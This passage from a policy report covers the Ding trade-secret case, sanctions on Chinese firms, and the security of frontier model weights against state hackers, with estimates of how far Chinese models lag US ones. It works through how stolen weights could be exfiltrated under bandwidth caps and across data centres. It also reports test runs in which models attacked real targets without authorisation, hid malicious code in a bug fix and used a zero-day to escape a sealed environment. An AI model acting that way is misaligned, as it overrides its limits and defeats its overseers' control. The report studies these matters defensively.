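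On 20 August, less than seven months after the conviction, Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding on the seven economic espionage counts but upheld the theft verdict. The intent required for espionage must exist at the time of the theft. Ding had finished copying the files by spring 2023, and the evidence of his interest in state customers dated from September to December. By then, in the judge's words, he had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)). None of his colleagues in China appeared to have government ties.

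The prosecutors replied that Ding could have planned from the start to work with state bodies, but they had little evidence of such a plan from 2022. They also pointed to his download in December 2023, when he was seeking state customers. This was a stronger argument, but Chhabria said they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft. A prosecution based on that download might have ended differently. Ding's lawyer said a few sentences at the trial would have fixed the problem.

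Ding's clumsiness may also have helped him, because an engineer with a detailed plan and a government buyer would have left better evidence of intent. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison, less one day. Ding must also serve two years of supervised release, repay nearly $190,000 and pay a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). For comparison, according to the Justice Department, another judge gave Chenguang Gong 46 months for a single count of trade secret theft after the engineer took more than 3,600 files on missile detection and related military technology. The direct military uses of Gong's files may explain much of the difference.

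The Justice Department is appealing against Ding's acquittal of espionage, and Ding is appealing against his conviction for theft. The government's task is difficult because it must persuade a higher court that a reasonable jury could have found the required intent on the evidence it heard.

### Sanctions without proof of espionage

On 19 October 2026, while the appeals were pending, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists Zhisuan, along with a company that manages investments for MiraclePlus and three related partnerships. The department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2022 law that lets it punish foreign companies for significant thefts of trade secrets. It had first used the law that February, against a Russian broker and two companies.

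The sanctions are severe for any company with American business. Treasury's sanctions on one MiraclePlus fund freeze its US property, forbid almost all transactions with it except imports of goods, and restrict loans from US banks (Mr. Sanctions, *October 19, 2026*, 2026). The sanctions probably matter little to Zhisuan, which was tiny, and more to MiraclePlus, which invests in many start-ups.

The State Department said Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft. It did not have to prove its case to a jury or show that the Chinese government was involved. How much MiraclePlus knew is less clear, since prosecutors in Ding's trial had portrayed it as one of the people and companies he deceived. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets (ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5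 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)).

### When prosecutors have proved a link to the state

Contracts and payments can provide the proof that was missing in Ding's case. Walter Liew, a California engineer, obtained DuPont's secret process for making a white pigment and, according to prosecutors, supplied it to companies in the state-owned Pangang Group under contracts worth about $28 million. A jury convicted him in 2014, and he received 15 years in prison. An intelligence officer's involvement is even clearer evidence. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to obtain jet engine technology from a GE Aviation employee. A US court convicted him of attempted economic espionage in 2021 and later sentenced him to 20 years.

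Chinese state-owned companies have been harder to convict. Prosecutors charged Pangang itself in 2012, then spent years arguing over how to serve court papers on it and whether it had immunity as part of a foreign state. They won both disputes, but in July 2026, a week into the trial, they dropped the case permanently and gave no reason.

The closest case in the chip industry ended in an acquittal. In 2018 prosecutors accused Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned memory chip maker, of obtaining designs from the US company Micron through engineers who had moved to UMC, Jinhua's Taiwanese partner. AI computers need memory, though this case concerned ordinary memory chips. UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Jinhua went to trial, and in 2024 a judge acquitted it, finding that the government had not proved its case.

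Several cases involving AI concern self-driving cars, but none has a proven link to the Chinese state. Xiaolang Zhang, an Apple engineer who planned to join the Chinese car maker XPeng, pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets from Apple's car project. XPeng said it had no record of receiving sensitive information from him. In 2023 prosecutors charged another former Apple engineer with taking material from the same project. He had flown to China the night agents searched his home in 2018, so a US court has not been able to try him.

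Many disputes over AI secrets have nothing to do with China, even when the engineer was born there. In 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking secrets about its Grok models when he was leaving for OpenAI. In the best-known criminal case, Anthony Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a file about self-driving cars from Google before he joined Uber. He was sentenced to 18 months in 2020, 50% longer than Ding's sentence, but President Trump pardoned him before he went to prison. Engineers evidently steal secrets to advance their careers without any government asking them to, which is one reason a theft alone is weak evidence of Chinese state involvement.

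### Know-how that moves lawfully with people

In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell his staff about Google's internal library, and asked whether any of it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. That is roughly the legal position, but memorised trade secrets remain protected, and Ding was still working for Google when he replied.

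Chinese companies can gain a great deal within those limits. ByteDance recruited Wu Yonghui, a long-serving Google researcher, in 2025 to lead basic research on its models, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI the same year. While earning his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, worked with Google researchers on published improvements to the transformer. All three could bring home an understanding of how leading American teams choose and run experiments without taking any documents.

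Such knowledge is hard to measure, but a 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution shows how much DeepSeek depended on US training. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of about 200 people named as authors on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at a US institution, and most of those had returned to China.

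Zegart and Johnston emphasise that the United States helped to train people who now work for a competitor. But engineers returning from Silicon Valley did not make up most of DeepSeek's team, and the figures suggest that the company could have recruited most of that team without any American help. Counting authors doesn't show how important the returnees were, since one experienced researcher may shape a project more than ten junior ones.

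Most leading Chinese researchers in the United States have stayed, though individual recruits who return to China can matter. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, followed 100 of the best who were working at US institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025.

### What the intelligence law shows

Many American officials doubt that a Chinese company can be independent of the state, and they often cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help.

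The law is good evidence that a Chinese company would struggle to refuse such a request. The company could expect little protection from the courts, which answer to the Communist Party, and it might be unable to tell its foreign customers about the request. If DeepSeek or Alibaba held stolen material, the government could probably obtain it.

But the government's power to demand help is not evidence that it has done so. The law applies to every Chinese company, so it doesn't help tell those that work with intelligence agencies from those with only commercial motives. China's foreign ministry has also said that the law does not require companies to break other countries' laws, although outsiders can't verify how agencies use it. US prosecutors would still have to show what a particular thief knew or intended. If the general duty to cooperate were enough, theft for any Chinese company would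 count as economic espionage, and the distinction that decided Ding's case would no longer exist.

The same caution applies to the US agencies' claim that distillation took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", because a government can know about and even welcome an activity without ordering it.

### The China Initiative and the cost of suspicion

The Justice Department has overestimated such links before. In 2018 it launched the China Initiative to prioritise Chinese economic espionage and related offences, but many of the cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions rather than stolen technology. According to the American Institute of Physics, critics complained that the department was aggressively prosecuting people who had at worst committed minor administrative offences.

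Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, became the best-known example. Prosecutors argued that he had defrauded NASA by failing to disclose his work for a Chinese university. His first trial ended without a verdict, and in September 2021 a judge acquitted him on every charge, as LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021) records. Four months later prosecutors dropped similar charges against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022 and moved its work into a wider programme that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

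At the end of 2021, MIT Technology Review found that only about a quarter of the China Initiative's defendants had been convicted. That figure overstates how often prosecutions failed, because many cases were still open and some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of US courts. Some prosecutions for trade secret theft succeeded. The failed cases are most useful as evidence against treating a Chinese affiliation as a sign of spying.

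The case against Ding was stronger, because he had plainly copied the files and lied about it. Yet Chhabria said at a hearing in April 2025 that he could not "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

Suspicion can also drive away people the United States wants to keep. In a survey of about 1,300 US-based academics of Chinese descent, published in 2023 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had considered leaving the country. Far fewer may actually leave, and people who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer. But even a few departures can harm the United States. In late 2023 one of Ding's employees compared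 their venture with the hardships of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. US officials accused Qian of communist sympathies in 1950 and held him under partial house arrest for five years. He then returned to China and led the development of its first ballistic missiles.

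## Could Chinese state hackers steal the weights of a frontier model?

No government, court or company has publicly confirmed that China has stolen a frontier model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful thief would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Anthropic says its defences are not designed to stop the most capable state attackers, and OpenAI is probably no better protected.

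Theft is also the only way to get a complete model that a US company keeps to itself, because distillers need a product they can query. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has at least one such model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company as calling Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Mythos 5 was Anthropic's strongest model available to outsiders at the time.

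### Five levels of security

RAND based its 2024 study of weight security on interviews with about 30 experts, including security staff at frontier companies and in government. The study defines five security levels according to which attackers each one should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
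| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy tracked |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; weights that stay encrypted even while chips use them; four independent layers |
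| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights on a network with no outside connection; eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how highly the attacking state prioritizes the target. A leading state can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones.

RAND sorted 38 methods of theft into nine classes. Four are ordinary hacking: running hostile code on a company's machines, stealing login details, defeating the system that checks them, and getting around the main defences, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. A fifth is specific to AI and includes distillation. The other four are eavesdropping or getting into isolated networks, breaking in physically, tampering with suppliers' products, and using people, through bribery, blackmail or a planted job applicant. Most of the 38 methods have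 been used successfully in real attacks. A company has to guard against all nine classes, because even excellent software security won't stop a bribed technician from stealing the weights.

State hackers differ from criminals partly in their supply of zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. A criminal group may find one, but a major intelligence service can keep a stock of them and reuse them, so each further attack takes little extra effort. RAND judged eight of the 38 methods feasible for state attackers but probably out of reach for anyone weaker.

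The experts largely agreed on what the lowest levels require but disagreed sharply about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

### Where the companies stand

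On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

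Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, and that it keeps details of its defences private to avoid helping attackers. OpenAI had not responded when Reuters published the story, which AsiaOne carried as *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Anthropic has a point, since outside reviewers can easily miss controls, though they can also miss vulnerabilities.

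Anthropic had said much the same about itself in its August risk report. A security commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company's protections cover criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine new zero-days. RAND's SL3 does include insiders, so the insider exclusion alone could put Anthropic slightly below that level.

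The commentary lists ten controls Anthropic uses to protect weights. These include requiring two people to approve access to the weights, making administrators with special cloud privileges log in again every hour, and limiting how much data can leave the company's systems. In the public version, Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not identify which six, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the controls are as a whole.

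The public evidence about OpenAI is thinner and rests mainly on Rosen and the newspaper's unnamed sources. Anthropic also said no frontier developer could stop the state attackers it had excluded. That is plausible, but Anthropic presumably knows much less about its rivals' defences than about its own.

Google has published targets instead of a rating. In 2025 its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out precautions for increasingly capable models, recommended security in line with SL4 for models able to automate AI research. Other developers have made looser promises. METR, which evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that each one committed the developer to protecting more capable models against more capable thieves. Anthropic's policy also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, up to and including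 the chief executive, and names SL4, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, though Anthropic does not meet that standard itself.

Some practices may be well below any of these targets. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. That would break one of RAND's requirements for SL2.

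### Six hours at full speed

The size of the weights gives defenders one advantage, because a larger file takes longer to send. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, at one byte each, would take up 2.8 terabytes, or 22.4 trillion bits. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take 22,400 seconds, a little over six hours.

| Outgoing speed | Time to send 2.8 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 37 minutes |
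| 1 gigabit per second | 6.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 2.6 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 26 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 259 days |

A hacker could steal the weights overnight if nothing restricts the connection. But a data centre that serves a language model mostly sends text, so it has little need to send out data that fast. At about four bytes per token, a centre producing a million tokens a second sends out only 4 megabytes a second.

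If the company capped outgoing data at that speed, a thief who took over the whole connection would need eight days, and customers would notice at once that their answers had stopped. A thief who used only 1 per cent of it to avoid attention would need more than two years, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model.

A cap is much weaker if the thief can take data from several places at once. Companies run the same model in many data centres, so a thief inside 20 of them could take a different twentieth of the file from each, which would cut the two years to about 40 days. Most advanced hacking groups remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND, so a skilled intruder could plausibly stay hidden for 40 days. Rounding the weights to half a byte each would halve that time, though it usually makes the model somewhat worse.

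Caps also have to allow for legitimate copying. When a company starts using a new data centre, it must send the entire model there, and a thief could try to intercept the transfer or attack the new site. Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it takes on computing power from more providers, some with weaker security than others. An intruder who controls the software that enforces a cap can turn the cap off, which is why RAND wants hardware to enforce it at SL4. A network cap also doesn't stop someone with physical access from copying 2.8 terabytes onto a pocket-sized drive.

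RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Based on the arithmetic, the limits are worth using for a model that mainly sends text to customers. They are less well suited to research, where engineers constantly move large files, and they do not protect ideas.

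### What hackers and leaks have exposed

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details of the company's technology. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives had told staff and the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

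In 2024 OpenAI said that a suspected Chinese group, which it called SweetSpecter, had tried to hack its employees. The group sent them emails that looked like requests for help with ChatGPT but carried malware able to take over a computer. OpenAI said it blocked the emails before they reached corporate inboxes, so by its account it lost nothing.

The 2026 impersonation campaign targeted people outside the companies. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the security firm Proofpoint attributed the campaign to TA419, a China-aligned group, based on its malware, servers and choice of targets. In February the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for comments on the military use of Claude. From July it posed as former US officials and invited experts to join a fake policy panel or help with a Senate report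 on export controls. Later messages contained malware or tried to obtain passwords. The group approached fewer than ten people, and Proofpoint concluded that it wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy, not to steal technology.

The leaks of 2025 and 2026 mostly came from carelessness or from suppliers:

- In 2025 an xAI employee accidentally published a key on the code-sharing site GitHub that let anyone who found it query unreleased Grok models. It kept working for about two months.
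- In November 2025 a hacker stole names, email addresses and similar details of OpenAI's API customers from Mixpanel, a company that analysed web traffic for OpenAI. OpenAI did not name a culprit.
- In March 2026 Anthropic left draft material about its unreleased Mythos model in public cloud storage, as Fortune reported and VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic's Reported 'Mythos' Leak Exposed an Unreleased Model* recounts. Days later, the company accidentally published the source code of its programming agent, Claude Code. Both were its own mistakes.
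- In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to get an API key. It had given them access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks, but nobody took weights or customer data, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The contractors could have used the model's answers for distillation, which was thezvi's main worry about the incident.

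Weights have leaked too, but not through any known Chinese operation. RAND counts one or arguably two cases in which the public obtained the weights of one of the best models of its time. The clear case was Meta's original LLaMA in 2023. The arguable one was a Mistral model that an employee of one of the French company's customers put online in January 2024. In both cases, the weights were probably leaked by people who had legitimate access to them.

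The best evidence that Chinese hackers can steal valuable technology from a leading US company dates from January 2010, when Google disclosed that an attack from China had taken some of its intellectual property. RAND lists the campaign, known as Operation Aurora, among those that began with targeted phishing, or deceptive emails sent to chosen people. Google's security has improved greatly since then, and stealing source code is different from copying several terabytes of weights. But the attack shows that hackers in China were already targeting commercial technology.

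### How much the silence tells us

If theft of frontier weights were easy and frequent, the public would probably have heard of a case by now. Companies investigate intrusions, employees talk to journalists, and US officials have been eager to publicise Chinese copying. The lack of a publicly known case is therefore some evidence against repeated or clumsy thefts.

The lack of a publicly known theft is poor evidence against a single careful one. Many national security experts told RAND that the public never learned of the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew about. The victim may not know about a theft either, and even if it does, it may have no duty to report it. California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it counts stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Anthropic's proposed rules for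 advanced AI (2026) would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights. OpenAI's handling of the 2023 intrusion shows that a company may also choose not to disclose a breach.

Anthropic says Alibaba and other Chinese companies were still querying Claude on a huge scale in July 2026 to distill it. A company that had Claude's weights could run the model itself and would not need thousands of fake accounts, so these companies probably did not have the weights of the Claude models they were using. This does not rule out theft by Chinese intelligence agencies, which might keep a stolen model for their own hackers and analysts and never share it with Alibaba.

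### Hackers with AI

On the day of the Financial Times report, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several US government agencies. The hackers reached sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Artex can automate attacks and move quickly from one organisation to the next, according to AsiaOne. US officials made the attribution, and Beijing routinely denies such accusations.

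If the officials are right, the breaches are bad news for AI companies, which are unlikely to have better protection than the CIA's most sensitive systems. But the breaches do not show that the same hackers could steal a frontier model. The hackers may have entered less protected parts of the agencies' networks. An AI company can also, in principle, keep its weights in a few places and watch them closely, while a government agency has to connect thousands of users to many old systems.

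AI probably helps attackers most with work that used to need many skilled people. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude from December 2025 to August 2026, argues that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. In one case, Chinese undergraduates ran what CyberScoop calls an "exploit foundry". In another, hackers with AI help used one stolen developer token, a kind of login credential, to take full control of a cloud system in about three hours.

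Tests of stronger models suggest the same. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several US models, with safeguards off and live internet access. In ten runs a model acted against real targets without authorisation, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. One model tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, a form of software supply-chain attack. In a separate test, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw, or zero-day, to escape from a sealed testing environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In RAND's 2024 scheme, a ready supply of zero-days was one of the things that distinguished states from lesser attackers. If a model can find them, lesser attackers will have some of a state's advantages.

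Chinese hackers may not need American models to help them steal weights. Anthropic says that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, has hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about open Chinese models, but the claim matters if it is even roughly right, because anyone can run an open-weight model without a US company monitoring its use. China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, is worried about the threat from US models. He named Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, though he did not say that anyone had used them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

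Defenders can use AI too. Anthropic uses its own models to look for weaknesses in its isolated testing environments, and US companies can find and repair flaws with models that attackers do not have. But repairs take time, and an attacker needs only one route that the defenders have missed. On balance, AI has probably made weight theft more likely in 2026 than it was when RAND published its levels, even if companies' defences have improved somewhat. Defences that stay the same protect less each year. AI helps attackers much less against a hardware limit on outgoing data or a storage network with no outside connection, which strengthens the case for SL4 and SL5 measures.

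### What hardening costs

Anthropic has given an unusually concrete account of what it gave up to improve its security. In early April 2026 it began a company-wide security effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

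If the 150 engineers spent ten weeks on this work, it took about 29 years of engineering time. The work reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to weights, blocked outgoing traffic from Anthropic's computing clusters by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity. Yet in August Anthropic still described the most capable state attackers as beyond the scope of its defences, and reaching SL4 would take considerably more work.

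Much of the burden of further security would fall on researchers, who study a model by running experiments on its weights, retraining copies and examining its internal calculations. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with access to perhaps a few dozen, while others thought such a drastic cut was neither necessary nor feasible. Better software can help by letting many people run approved experiments without being able to copy the weights, but someone has to build it, and an unusual experiment would need new approval. Blocking outgoing network traffic causes similar delays whenever a team needs a new outside tool.

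SL5 would change daily work even more, and would certainly rule out the FAR.AI speaker's laptops. Engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a fault that had stopped an important system. RAND also found that companies need new hardware before they can serve customers over the internet at that level, and that some of the measures could take years.

Whether SL4 is worthwhile depends partly on how likely a theft is. Suppose, for illustration, that SL4 slowed a company's research by 10 per cent for a year, a loss of 1.2 months of progress. If a theft would shorten the US lead by six months, there would have to be a more than 20 per cent chance that SL4 prevented one to justify the delay to protect the lead alone. The case for SL4 is stronger when the harm a stolen model could do is included, since the thieves could use it for hacking without the original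 company's safeguards.

A company that improves its security alone also gets only part of the benefit, because a thief can steal a similar model from a less careful competitor. Competition therefore discourages each company from spending as much on security as would be best for all of them. That supports the view of Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, who told the Financial Times that the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

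## How many months do Chinese models trail US ones?

In mid-2026, most broad measures put the best Chinese model four to seven months behind the best US model on sale. Results on narrower tests ranged from a Chinese lead to a lag of more than seven months. The gap has probably grown since then, because US companies released much stronger models in October and November.

### Turning points into months

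To measure the lag in months, an analyst needs a common scale for models evaluated on different tests, and the dates when US models reached each score on that scale.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks into such a scale. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50 per cent on it, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. Each model has a single ability score. Its predicted result on a benchmark is

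result = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, models with abilities of 140, 150 and 160 should score 12, 50 and 88 per cent. With a slope of 0.05, they would score 38, 50 and 62 per cent. A benchmark with the lower slope separates these three models less well, but it stays useful over a wider range of abilities, as Epoch AI points out.

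A computer searches for the difficulties, slopes and abilities that best reproduce all the known results. Because this method accounts for difficulty, models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, and one that gets 30 per cent on a hard benchmark can rank above one that gets 80 per cent on an easy one. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The main weakness is that each model gets a single score, so a model that is excellent at programming and poor at mathematics gets a middling number that describes neither skill.

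For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 151.6. The first US model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, five months before K2.6. GPT-5 scored slightly lower than K2.6, at 150.0, and came out more than eight months before it. The US frontier therefore passed K2.6's level between those two releases, so K2.6 trailed by five to eight and a half months.

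The alternative is to use the average rate of progress. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. On the day K2.6 came out, the best US model on sale was GPT-5.4 Pro, with 157.7:

(157.7 − 151.6) ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 5.2 months

Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the same calculation gave more than six and a half months.

These results are less precise than they look. Epoch AI's margin of error puts K2.6's score between 148.4 and 159.3, a range equal to about nine months of progress. Much of that error is probably common to all models, so the gap between two models is more certain than either score. Scores also change as new results come in. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 144.6 in Epoch AI's data up to December 2025 and 146.5 in a later version, a difference equal to about a month and a half of progress.

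The estimated gap also depends on whether it is counted from a US model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. In July 2025, Alibaba released a Qwen3 reasoning model that scored just below o3, three months after o3's release and seven months after its announcement. Almost all published estimates count from release, so they leave out whatever US companies have built but not yet released.

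### The main estimates

Epoch AI, which has the longest series, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025. Its average lag for open-weight models from any country is shorter, at three months in 2025 and four since January 2026. The four-month figure may be too low. Epoch AI also reports an average gap of 8 points for 2026, which would take almost seven months to gain at 14 points a year, and K2.6, one of the strongest open models of spring 2026, was at least five months behind. The figure may be lower because Epoch AI counts near ties as matches.

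Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported that the best US model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That percentage means little, because the leaderboard uses chess-style ratings with an arbitrary zero. If the best models were rated about 1,500, a 2.7 per cent gap would be 40 points, and voters would prefer the US model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. There is no obvious way to convert that preference into months.

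Governments have tested hacking more carefully than any other AI skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave models 70 short security tasks and a simulated attack on a company network. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched US models four months older on the short tasks. On the network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier for hacking. UK AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long job.

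In July UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading US models did so on 20 flaws on average. In a 32-step attack on the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best US models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it can break into a small, poorly defended network.

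The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards for these tests, so the results compare what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

Epoch AI later built a version of the ECI for cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3 scored 160 on it, between GPT-5.4, from March, and GPT-5.5, from April. Some models' scores are based on only a few tests.

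The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a popular index that averages several benchmarks, with weights chosen by its staff. The company reports gaps in points, but the analyst scaling01 converted one of them into months using the same method as for the ECI. The table lists the results by date.

| Period | Measured by | Comparison with the best US models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI, ECI | Best Chinese models | 7 months behind on average; range 4 to 14 |
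| 2025 | Epoch AI, ECI | Best open-weight models | 3 months behind on average |
| January to September 2025 | UK AISI, hacking tests | Best open-weight models | 6 to 10 months behind |
| Early 2026 | Stanford, users' votes | Best Chinese model | 2.7 per cent behind |
| From January 2026 | Epoch AI, ECI | Best open-weight models | 4 months behind on average |
| July 2026 | UK AISI, hacking tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months behind |
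| July 2026 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | About 1.5 months behind |
| July 2026 | scaling01, ECI | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind; forward-looking lag about 11 |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI, ExploitBench | Kimi K3 | 32.2 per cent against 76.2 |
| October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart, cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months behind |
| 23 October 2026 | Artificial Analysis, old index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 points against 58 |
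| 27 October 2026 | Artificial Analysis, new index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 points against 58 |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis, new index | MiniMax-M4 | 47 points against 65 |

### Kimi K3: six weeks or five months?

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 persuaded some observers that China had caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that Chinese models lag by six to eight months. Only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index, and both were less than six weeks old.

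scaling01's two estimates for K3 differ mainly because the two scales contain different tests. Programming and work as an agent made up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index at the time, and K3 was very good at both. It took first place on a leaderboard where people judge web pages that models have built, with a rating of 1,679 against 1,631 for Fable 5. But The Decoder reports that it solved only about 39 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, where some US models came close to 90 per cent. On FrontierMath it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, according to scaling01, and that model was seven months old.

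Moonshot's own announcement was even more favourable. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported, but 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work. None tested hacking or work with long documents, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics among them. Companies, including US ones, naturally report the tests they do well on.

The ECI is the better guide to overall ability, because it draws on more kinds of test and Epoch AI doesn't choose the weights by hand. But K3's score of 155.5 was preliminary, with a 90 per cent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. A score at the top of that interval would be higher than GPT-5.4 Pro's and would make the lag less than 4.4 months.

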